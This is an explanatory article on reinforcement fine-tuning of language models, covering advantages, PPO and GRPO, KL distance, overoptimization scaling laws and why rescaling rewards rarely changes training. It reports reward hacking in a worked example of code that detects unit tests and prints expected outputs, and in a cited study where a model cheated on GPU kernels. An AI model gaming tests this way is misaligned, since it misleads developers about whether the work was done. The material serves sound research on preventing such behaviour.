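# What sets the effective strength of optimization pressure in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

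## What happens to a language model in one step of training on a reward?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model writes an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of existing text, which is called pretraining, and then usually train it on example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores each one, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable.

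The score is called the reward, or more exactly the proxy reward, because it only stands in for what the developers want. An answer can therefore score well without doing what the developers meant the score to measure, which is called reward hacking. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning the probability distribution over answers that the network gives for each prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy from the start of training, used for comparison. A rollout is one answer that the policy writes during training and that then receives a score.

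Each update changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make texts that the model wrote itself more or less likely. The procedure never shows the model a correct answer to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in this way for 10,400 updates, and that its accuracy on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

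### One update, in order

To begin an update, the trainer samples answers, called rollouts, from the current policy for a batch of prompts, often several per prompt. Each DeepSeek-R1-Zero update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 such batches, so the later batches in each round came from a policy several updates out of date.

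The next step is to score the answers, commonly with a learned reward model or an automatic check. A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people (or another model) would prefer, typically after training on pairs of answers to the same question. OpenAI used one for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). An automatic check is a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against unit tests, small programs that test whether the code gives the right output. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that the literature calls scores from such checks rule-based or verifiable rewards.

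DeepSeek chose automatic checks for its reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with learned reward models in large-scale training. It did use reward models for general helpfulness, which no program can verify, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that more updates on that signal may lead to reward hacking. An automatic check avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but bad work may still pass it.

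The third step turns the reward into an advantage. The trainer subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward for the same prompt, and what remains tells how much better or worse the rollout did than expected. Training then raises the log-probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, builds every algorithm from this rule, the policy gradient. For a single rollout and the plainest kind of optimizer it reads:

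θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the rollout, θ is the network's parameters, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that rollout. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. The advantage A is a single number. Its sign determines whether the parameters move along that direction or against it, and its size determines how strongly. The learning rate η scales the whole update. In practice, the trainer averages the product of A and the gradient over all rollouts in the batch before updating the parameters.

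The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of the expected reward. Training aims to increase the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y | x) · r(y) over all possible texts y, where r(y) is the reward. Its gradient is the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y | x), which has too many terms to compute. But ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, so the sum equals the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over texts drawn from the policy, and a few hundred rollouts are enough to estimate that average roughly.

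Subtracting a baseline leaves this average unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the rollout it is applied to. The probabilities of all texts always add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it. The baseline does reduce noise. If all rewards were positive and there were no baseline, training would push up the probability of every sampled rollout, and the difference between good and bad rollouts would emerge only over many samples.

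A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so when the whole rollout receives one advantage, training pushes every token's log-probability in the same direction, including tokens that didn't affect the result. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course that accompanies the book, does the calculation in three lines of code, which take the mean reward, subtract it from each reward, and multiply the results by the log-probabilities.

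The parameter update completes the loop, which then starts again. The averaged gradient contains one number per parameter, and the plain rule above would multiply each number by η. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, instead recommend Adam, an optimizer that sets the step separately for each parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to compare a parameter's recent average gradient with the gradient's recent typical size, so that the step rarely exceeds the learning rate by much. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the value for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Adam would move a single parameter by about three millionths at most.

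### Where PPO and GRPO get the baseline

Two algorithms are common in the literature on language models, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues first tested on simulated robots and Atari games, uses a second network, called the value network. This network takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. The prediction changes from token to token, so the advantage does too, and PPO can credit the part of an answer that raised the expected reward.

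The value network adds to the memory that training needs. Lambert counts four networks in memory for a standard PPO run: the policy, the value network, the reference model and the reward model. For a model of seven billion parameters, these take about 56 gigabytes in total, not counting the working memory used during training. The value network is also hard to train well. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a half-finished answer gives little basis for predicting the final reward, because the model may later retract what it wrote earlier in a long chain of reasoning.

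Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses no value network. The policy samples several answers, or rollouts, to the same question (64 in the original experiments), and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each rollout's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns the resulting advantage to every token in the rollout. A rollout's advantage therefore depends on the other rollouts in its group. A correct answer gets a large advantage when the others are wrong, but zero advantage when they are all correct too, because its reward then equals the average.

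Both algorithms commonly include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward before computing advantages, whereas GRPO adds it to the training objective as a separate term. Both also use clipping, which limits how much use training can make of one batch of rollouts. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO in these terms, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does the same for GRPO with a reward of either 1 or 0.

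### A prompt with three possible answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a program, and the reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. In 19% of its attempts, the reference model writes a legitimate program that passes most of the tests, for a reward of 0.8. In 1%, it writes an exploit, code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected results, for a reward of 1. The other 80% fail and get a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.162, and subtracting it from each attempt's reward gives that attempt's advantage.

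| Answer | Probability | Proxy reward | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 19% | 0.8 | +0.638 | +0.121 |
| Exploit | 1% | 1 | +0.838 | +0.008 |
| Failure | 80% | 0 | −0.162 | −0.130 |

Each time the exploit appears, it gets a push about 1.3 times as strong as a good answer does, but it rarely appears. The last column gives the average push for the simplest possible policy, which has a separate adjustable score for each answer. Under that policy, the average push for the good answer is more than fourteen times that for the exploit. Early training on this prompt would look like a success. However, a policy that exploits the tests every time earns the highest possible average reward, 1, compared with 0.8 for a policy that always gives the good answer.

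The effect of a step also depends on chance. The exploit appears at least once in about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts and about 47% of groups of 64. When it does not appear, no rollout in the group directly reinforces it. About 3% of groups of 16 contain only failures and have no effect under GRPO.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe a more severe case in *Kevin*. They used GRPO to train models to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, and rewarded kernels that were correct and fast. A small model with seven billion parameters often cheated by calling the existing implementation it was supposed to replace. Baronio and colleagues think the cheating kernels were probably the only ones in their groups to earn any reward, and that dividing by the standard deviation then reinforced them disproportionately. They switched to a more capable starting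 model, which could produce honest kernels to compete with the cheats, and later tightened the checks so that known cheats scored zero. In the invented prompt above, honest answers are common from the start, and the danger comes later in training.

### Can a trainer cut the bonus?

A trainer who worries about the exploit might try to weaken the incentive for it by multiplying every reward by a factor c of 0.1. The good answer then receives 0.08 instead of 0.8, the exploit receives 0.1 instead of 1, and the failure still receives 0. All the advantages shrink to a tenth of their former size, and according to the policy-gradient formula, the gradient does too.

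Cutting every reward to a tenth may not change the model's update. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also falls to a tenth, so the two reductions cancel. The Adam optimizer is applied after that, and Kingma and Ba list as one of its advantages that rescaling the gradient doesn't change the size of its steps.

The size of the reward is also only one of the settings within a trainer's control. The main ones are these, with the ranges that Lambert gives as illustrations for PPO on language models:

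- the number of updates: how many times the parameters change before training stops
- the learning rate η: how far one update moves the parameters (1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶)
- the batch size: how many prompts feed one round of training (256 to 1,024), with one or more rollouts each
- the number of passes: how often training reuses the same rollouts (2 to 6)
- the clipping range ε: how far a token's probability can shift on one batch before the incentive to shift it further disappears (0.1 to 0.2)
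- the entropy coefficient τ: how large a bonus the objective gives for keeping the policy's outputs varied
- the KL coefficient β: how heavily the objective charges for distance from the reference model (0.01 to 0.1)
- the pretraining coefficient: how much weight ordinary text prediction gets alongside the reward
- the reward scale c: the factor that multiplies every reward

Published GRPO runs have used values well outside these ranges. The KL coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Baronio and colleagues set it to 0 so that their model could move freely away from its starting point, and they clipped at 0.2 on the lower side and 0.28 on the upper. The first reinforcement stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used a clipping range of 10.

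## How can the strength of the push be measured?

Some of these settings affect speed, which is how much the policy changes in one update. Some affect distance, which is how much the policy differs from the reference model when training stops. Others affect the endpoint, which is the policy that unlimited training would produce. All three are part of optimization strength, which is how far and how selectively training has shifted the policy toward the outputs with the highest proxy reward.

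The prompt with three possible answers shows why one number cannot measure speed, distance and endpoint together. Its endpoint is the policy that writes the exploit every time. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the speed but doesn't change the endpoint, and with twice as many updates the distance is also about the same. Stopping after 50 updates limits only the distance. To move the endpoint, the trainer has to change what training maximizes, for example by repairing the tests so that the exploit scores zero, or by penalizing the policy for its distance from the reference model.

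### KL divergence

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one prompt it is

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each. The logarithm compares the two probabilities, and the sum averages that comparison over the answers that the policy writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero.

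Suppose that training has moved the policy on the example prompt from 19% good answers, 1% exploits and 80% failures to 60%, 10% and 30%. The KL divergence is then

0.6 · log(0.60/0.19) + 0.1 · log(0.10/0.01) + 0.3 · log(0.30/0.80) = 0.69 + 0.23 − 0.29 = 0.63 nats.

A policy that always writes the good answer is log(1/0.19) = 1.66 nats from the reference model. The endpoint, a policy that always writes the exploit, is log(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats away, because the reference model wrote the exploit less often than the good answer.

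Trainers estimate the KL by averaging the log-ratio over answers sampled from the policy. Some researchers report it per token and others per answer. For a 500-token answer, 0.05 nats per token is 25 nats per answer.

Lambert notes that researchers watch the KL closely during training, since a very large value can point to a bug. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, describes four runs in which the KL was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 updates. The policy had hardly moved, so those runs could not show whether the training method worked. In a run where the model did learn, the KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084.

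The learning rate is no better than the number of updates as a substitute for measuring distance. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares the optimizers AdamW and Muon in GRPO runs on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. At the same learning rate, AdamW moved the policy further from its starting point.

### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

A figure such as 5.9 nats is hard to interpret without a comparison, and best-of-n sampling provides one. The reference model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets only the one with the highest proxy reward. This changes no parameters, and a larger n selects more strongly for proxy reward.

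The KL divergence of this procedure has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that a given answer beats. If no two answers have the same reward, best-of-n makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n−1) · log u, and log u averages −1/n over the winning answers, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives about 1.8 nats, and for n = 1,000 about 5.9. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats.

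Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL, although many researchers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact only when the reference model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n samples. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and is rewarded for 1. The KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula's value grows without limit.

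The example prompt also has only three kinds of answer, so the true KL falls short of the formula there:

| Candidates (n) | KL by the formula | True KL | Good answers | Exploits | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 19% | 1% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 55% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.51 | 82% | 15% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.87 | 37% | 63% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.60 | 0.004% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

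The share of good answers peaks at about 15 candidates. With more candidates, the exploits displace good answers while the average proxy reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

### The experiment with a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in real language models. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO and recorded how the gold reward changed.

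It rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)
- PPO: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ by method and proxy. Roughly, a sets how quickly the gold reward rises, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. The PPO curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

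The measure d uses the square root of KL because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL rose roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d rose roughly linearly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

A larger proxy model allowed more optimization before the peak. For PPO, a could stay the same for every proxy size while b fell as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so a small increase in a/b moves it a lot. In a hypothetical example, raising a/b from 2 to 3 would move the peak from 7 nats to 55.

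Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error in the proxy. Random noise wastes part of the selection, which lowers a, but in their simple model noise alone never makes the gold reward fall. The gold reward falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

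PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. A PPO policy with the same KL as best-of-1,000, about 5.9 nats, has therefore not undergone the same selection, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The two methods looked much more similar when plotted against the proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which they had set to zero in all their other PPO runs. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping earlier. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a similar proxy result for an 8-billion-parameter model training on mathematics, which reached the same training reward at a lower KL when the penalty was stronger. Lambert's textbook, however, states that a higher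 penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, an effect Gao and colleagues looked for and did not find. Their measurement deserves more weight than the textbook's unsupported claim, though they warn that the result may depend on the other settings.

It is also unclear whether the same KL distance is safe for every model size. In this experiment, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which trained models from another family, concludes that the workable KL budget depends on the model.

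Quality also rose and then fell as KL grew in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. Some runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The PPO curve fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so we cannot tell from these data which form is right.

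### How much distance can the preference data support?

The amount of data behind the proxy matters too, and Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. The trainer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the policy at most K nats from the reference model. The gain in average gold reward is then at most

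σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The proof sets two limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. The first depends on the policy's distance from the reference model. The reference model samples answers independently of their reward, so the rewards of those answers follow the normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain of any policy within K nats of the reference model to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive number t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

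The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives no gain on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum is at most σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves gains unused and a larger one risks optimizing the proxy's errors. Ten times as much preference data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The rule does not give a starting value for the budget, because p is an idealized quantity that they do not measure.

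Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and tested proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimization and examined how this peak grew with M. A curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Curves in √M and M fitted far worse. A curve in log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results therefore strongly support very slow growth, but give weaker support to the square root.

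Two features of the experiment limit its use to a trainer. The fits concern the height of the peak, but the advice concerns the KL at which to stop. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They used best-of-n, with up to 8,192 candidates, and policy tilting, which reweights a pool of answers from the reference model by an exponential function of each answer's proxy reward. PPO uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n, so a trainer can't apply a KL limit in nats from this experiment directly to reinforcement fine-tuning.

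### What the same KL can conceal

A large distance is sometimes a sign that a model is exploiting its reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on two rewards at once, such as correctness and brevity. To decide which reward should take priority, they first trained briefly on each alone and chose the one that moved the policy least, reasoning that an easily exploited reward causes large shifts toward shortcuts. This method selected correctness in every setting they tried.

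In general, though, distance from the reference model does not identify hacking. On the example prompt, a policy that always writes the good answer lies 1.66 nats from the reference model. So does a policy that writes the exploit 51% of the time and the good answer 9% of the time, keeping the old ratio of good answers to failures. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues more generally that a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit, while a large change can lead to regions where the proxy is accurate.

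Averaging KL over prompts can also hide large changes on a few of them. If a policy switches entirely to the exploit on one prompt in a hundred and stays the same on the others, its average KL is only 0.046 nats. Rare behavior within a single prompt adds little KL too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a policy that matches the reference model except that it gives one particular answer a fraction α of the time. If the reference model gives that answer with a much smaller probability q, the KL is about α · log(α/q). For an answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, this is 0.09 nats. If the proxy reward for that answer is mistakenly 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10.

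Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not exponentially rare, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL close to zero, with no real improvement. The two reward models they examined did not appear to have heavy-tailed errors. A policy that produced their best adversarial text 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain about 0.02 in reward. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as the share of tests passed, cannot have this problem.

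Change can be just as concentrated within an answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after two kinds of reinforcement fine-tuning on problems with checkable answers. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of token positions under one method and more than 98% under the other. The improvement came from the few remaining positions. Under the second method, letting the trained model choose fewer than 4% of the tokens in the original model's answers raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 8% to 25%. Letting the original model choose about 5% of the tokens in the trained model's answers removed the gain.

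Other measures of distance weight rare answers differently. Swapping the policy and the reference model in the KL formula changes the result. For best-of-16, the limits in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) are 1.8 nats in the usual direction and 12.2 in the other. The χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and then subtracts one, gives much more weight to answers that the reference model rarely writes. It is 4.3 for the policy that always gives the good answer and 25 for the one that exploits the tests 51% of the time, although their KL is the same. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it to guarantee a minimum gain in true reward, given how closely the proxy and the true reward correlate under the reference model. But the χ² divergence does not depend on whether an answer is good, so a rare correct answer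 raises it as much as an equally rare exploit.

Neither a distance measure nor the proxy reward can replace a separate check of quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which the proxy reward favored surface features of legal writing, such as citations. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, and the features it counted shifted strongly in the intended direction. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03 and never showed the early rise that Gao and colleagues had seen.

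## Why does making every reward smaller usually change nothing?

Multiplying every reward by a factor c, such as 0.1, usually leaves the optimization pressure unchanged, because GRPO and the Adam optimizer each divide by a quantity that shrinks in proportion to the rewards. Either division alone is enough to cancel c.

### The division inside each group

Take a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, which are not all equal. Call their mean μ and their standard deviation σ, and multiply every reward by the same positive number c. The mean becomes cμ. Each reward's distance from the mean becomes c(rᵢ − μ), so the average squared distance grows by a factor of c², and its square root, the standard deviation, becomes cσ. The advantage of rollout i is then

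(c·rᵢ − c·μ) / (c·σ) = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

which is its value for c = 1.

Suppose a group on the example prompt contains one exploit, one good answer and two failures, with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.456, so the advantages are about 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. Multiplying every reward by 0.01 also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 0.01, to 0.0045 and about 0.00456, so the advantages stay the same.

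Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect either, since subtracting the mean removes it. Rewards of 100, 99.8, 99 and 99 would train the model exactly as 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 do. Only the order and relative spacing of the rewards affect training.

The cancellation is not quite exact in practice. Programs add a small constant δ to the standard deviation so that a group with identical rewards doesn't cause a division by zero. With δ included, the advantage is

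c·(rᵢ − μ) / (c·σ + δ) = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ/c),

so a small c works like a large δ. If δ is 0.0001, the advantages in the example shrink by about 2% at c = 0.01. At c = 0.0001 they fall to about 31% of their former size. If δ is 0.000001, the same two reductions require c = 0.0001 and c = 0.000001.

A trainer could in principle weaken the advantages this way, but the reduction would be uneven. At c = 0.0001 and δ = 0.0001, the advantages in a group with a standard deviation of 0.05 shrink to about 5% of their original size, while those in the example group shrink to 31%. Adam also rescales the gradients computed from these smaller advantages.

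### Adam divides again

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. If g is the parameter's gradient at the current update, then

m ← b₁·m + (1 − b₁)·g

v ← b₂·v + (1 − b₂)·g².

The first average, m, tracks the gradient itself, and the square root of v tracks its typical size. The decay rates b₁ and b₂ (most papers write them as β₁ and β₂) determine how far back each average reaches, and common values are 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too low at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing them, after t updates, by 1 − b₁ᵗ and 1 − b₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. It then moves the parameter by

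η · m̂ / (√v̂ + δ′),

where η is the learning rate and δ′ is Adam's own small constant against division by zero.

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that c drops out of this step even when the advantages are only centered on the group mean and nothing divides them by a standard deviation. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies every such advantage by c, and therefore every gradient too. The average m starts at zero and each update adds c times the former amount to it, so m is always c times its former value. The average v takes in squared gradients, so it is always c² times its former value. The step becomes

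η · c·m̂ / (c·√v̂ + δ′) = η · m̂ / (√v̂ + δ′/c),

and as long as δ′/c is negligible beside √v̂, this is the step for c = 1. The variant AdamW, which most GRPO trainers use, also shrinks every parameter by a small fixed fraction at each update. That fraction doesn't depend on the gradient, so c doesn't affect it.

The result matters most for variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. The best known is Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025. Switching to it removes the first cancellation but not the second.

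The proof requires the reward to be the only source of the gradient, so it does not cover objectives that also contain, for example, a KL penalty. The same factor must multiply every reward, starting from the first update. In an example from Fontana and colleagues, replacing rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with 0, 50 and 100 changes nothing, but replacing them with 0, 49 and 100 alters their relative spacing. The proof also requires δ′ to stay small.

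That last condition can fail without the trainer noticing. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, sets δ′ to 10⁻⁸ by default, but some reinforcement learning programs set it to 10⁻⁵, and papers often don't report the value. In a large model, the gradient of a single parameter can be small enough for this difference to matter. If the gradient over seven billion parameters has a total length of 0.1, its root mean square per parameter is 0.1/√(7 × 10⁹), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. For a parameter with a gradient of this size, cutting the rewards to a tenth reduces Adam's step by only about 7% when δ′ is 10⁻⁸. When δ′ is 10⁻⁵, the same cut makes the step about nine times smaller, because δ′ dominates the denominator and Adam behaves almost like the plain rule. Two laboratories could therefore get opposite results from the same experiment on reward size because they used different values of δ′,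 and neither might report the value it used.

*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that smaller advantages need not slow a policy down. It multiplies each token's advantage by a weight of at most 1, which is largest where the model was most uncertain. It applies the weights after the division by the standard deviation, so only Adam can cancel the reduction. Although the weights average about 0.2, the policy moved up to 2.3 times further in KL divergence than with equal weights, while the parameters moved no further. The weights differ from token to token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking every advantage by the same factor, but it fits the claim that the distribution of credit matters, not its total.

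### What if the trainer cuts the rewards halfway through?

Adam needs time to adapt when the factor changes during training, because its averages still contain the old gradients. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for a simple case, in which a parameter's gradient is constant for t₀ updates and then k times as large. After n further updates, the step is larger than it would have been without the change by a factor of

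F = (1 + (k − 1)·w₁) / √(1 + (k² − 1)·w₂).

Here w₁ is the share of m̂ that comes from the n newest gradients, equal to (1 − b₁ⁿ)/(1 − b₁^(t₀+n)), and w₂ is the corresponding share of v̂. The numerator of F describes how m̂ responds to the change, and the denominator describes how √v̂ responds. Immediately after the change, both shares are small and F is close to 1. In the long run, both shares approach 1 and F returns to k/√(k²) = 1. In between, m̂ has adapted but v̂ has not, because with the common decay rates m̂ mostly reflects the last ten updates and v̂ the last thousand.

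Zhao and colleagues state the formula for increases (k ≥ 1), but the algebra also holds for cuts. The table shows its results for a tenfold increase and a tenfold cut after 1,000 updates, with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999.

| Updates since the change | Step after a tenfold increase | Step after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 × | 0.91 × |
| 10 | 4.30 × | 0.42 × |
| 100 | 2.57 × | 0.11 × |
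| 1,000 | 1.17 × | 0.19 × |
| 3,000 | 1.02 × | 0.49 × |

The effect of the increase has almost disappeared after 1,000 updates, but the cut still has a strong effect after 3,000. After a tenfold cut, the old squared gradients are a hundred times larger than the new ones, so they dominate v̂ until their weight in the average falls below about one percent. In a run of 1,700 updates, like the final stage of DeepSeek-R1, a tenfold cut at update 1,000 would leave the step at about 16% of its normal size when training ended.

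A late cut can therefore slow training for a long time if nothing else cancels it. Under GRPO, the division inside each group removes the new factor before Adam receives any gradient, so the table doesn't apply. How long the slowdown lasts also depends on b₂. With b₂ at 0.95, which Fontana and colleagues call typical, the step is back to about 79% of its normal size 100 updates after the cut. Real gradients vary from one update to the next, so these figures indicate how long the adjustment takes but don't predict how any one parameter will change.

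### Gradient-norm clipping

If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, often 1, many trainers also scale it down to that threshold before passing it to Adam, keeping its direction. This gradient-norm clipping is separate from the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which concerns token probabilities.

If the clipping threshold is 1 and every gradient is longer than that, clipping alone cancels c, because gradients of length 40 and 4 both end up with length 1. If every gradient is shorter, clipping does nothing and Adam cancels c as before. But when only some gradients exceed the threshold, c changes how much each batch counts relative to the others. For example, suppose two successive batches produce gradients of length 0.5 and 4 at c = 1. Clipping shortens the second gradient to 1, so the second batch counts twice as much as the first in Adam's average. At c = 0.1 the lengths are 0.05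 and 0.4, so neither is clipped and the second batch counts eight times as much. At c = 10 both are clipped to 1 and the batches count equally.

Smaller rewards give relatively more influence to batches with unusually large gradients. This changes which batches shape the policy, but it doesn't reliably weaken the optimization pressure. This effect is also why Zhao and colleagues require clipping to be inactive for their lemma. Under GRPO, scaling every reward by a common factor c doesn't have this effect, because c has already cancelled out of the gradient.

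### Small differences become large ones

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of making every reward smaller, but it also enlarges small differences between rewards. If four rollouts receive 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If they receive 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are the same, apart from a reduction of about 2% when δ is 0.0001. With only two rollouts in a group, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher. Ignoring δ, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether they scored 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.999.

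This makes an exploit more dangerous at the end of training than at the beginning. Suppose the policy has learned to write the good answer almost every time, and a group of 16 contains 15 good answers with a reward of 0.8 and one exploit with a reward of 1. The exploit's reward is 0.19 above the average. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.048 gives an advantage of 3.87, the same as if the good answers had earned 0. Lowering the exploit's reward from 1 to 0.801 would leave its advantage in this group at 3.87.

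Narrowing the gap between the rewards for the exploit and the good answer does help while failures are still common. In the group with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the exploit has an advantage of 1.21 and the good answer 0.77. If the exploit's reward is 0.801 instead of 1, both have an advantage of about 1. This changes the relative spacing of the rewards, which multiplying them all by a common factor can't do. Once the failures disappear, the gap between the exploit and the good answer is the only one left, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it to the same size however small it was. Baronio and colleagues suspected that a related effect was behind their small model's cheating on GPU kernels.

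### The dark room

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used GRPO to train language-model agents of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Finishing a task earned a reward of 10 and failing earned 0. Because success was rare at first, Wang added a small bonus for predicting what would happen next. At every step the model had to predict details such as where it would be and whether it would see any objects, and a program compared this prediction with the next observation.

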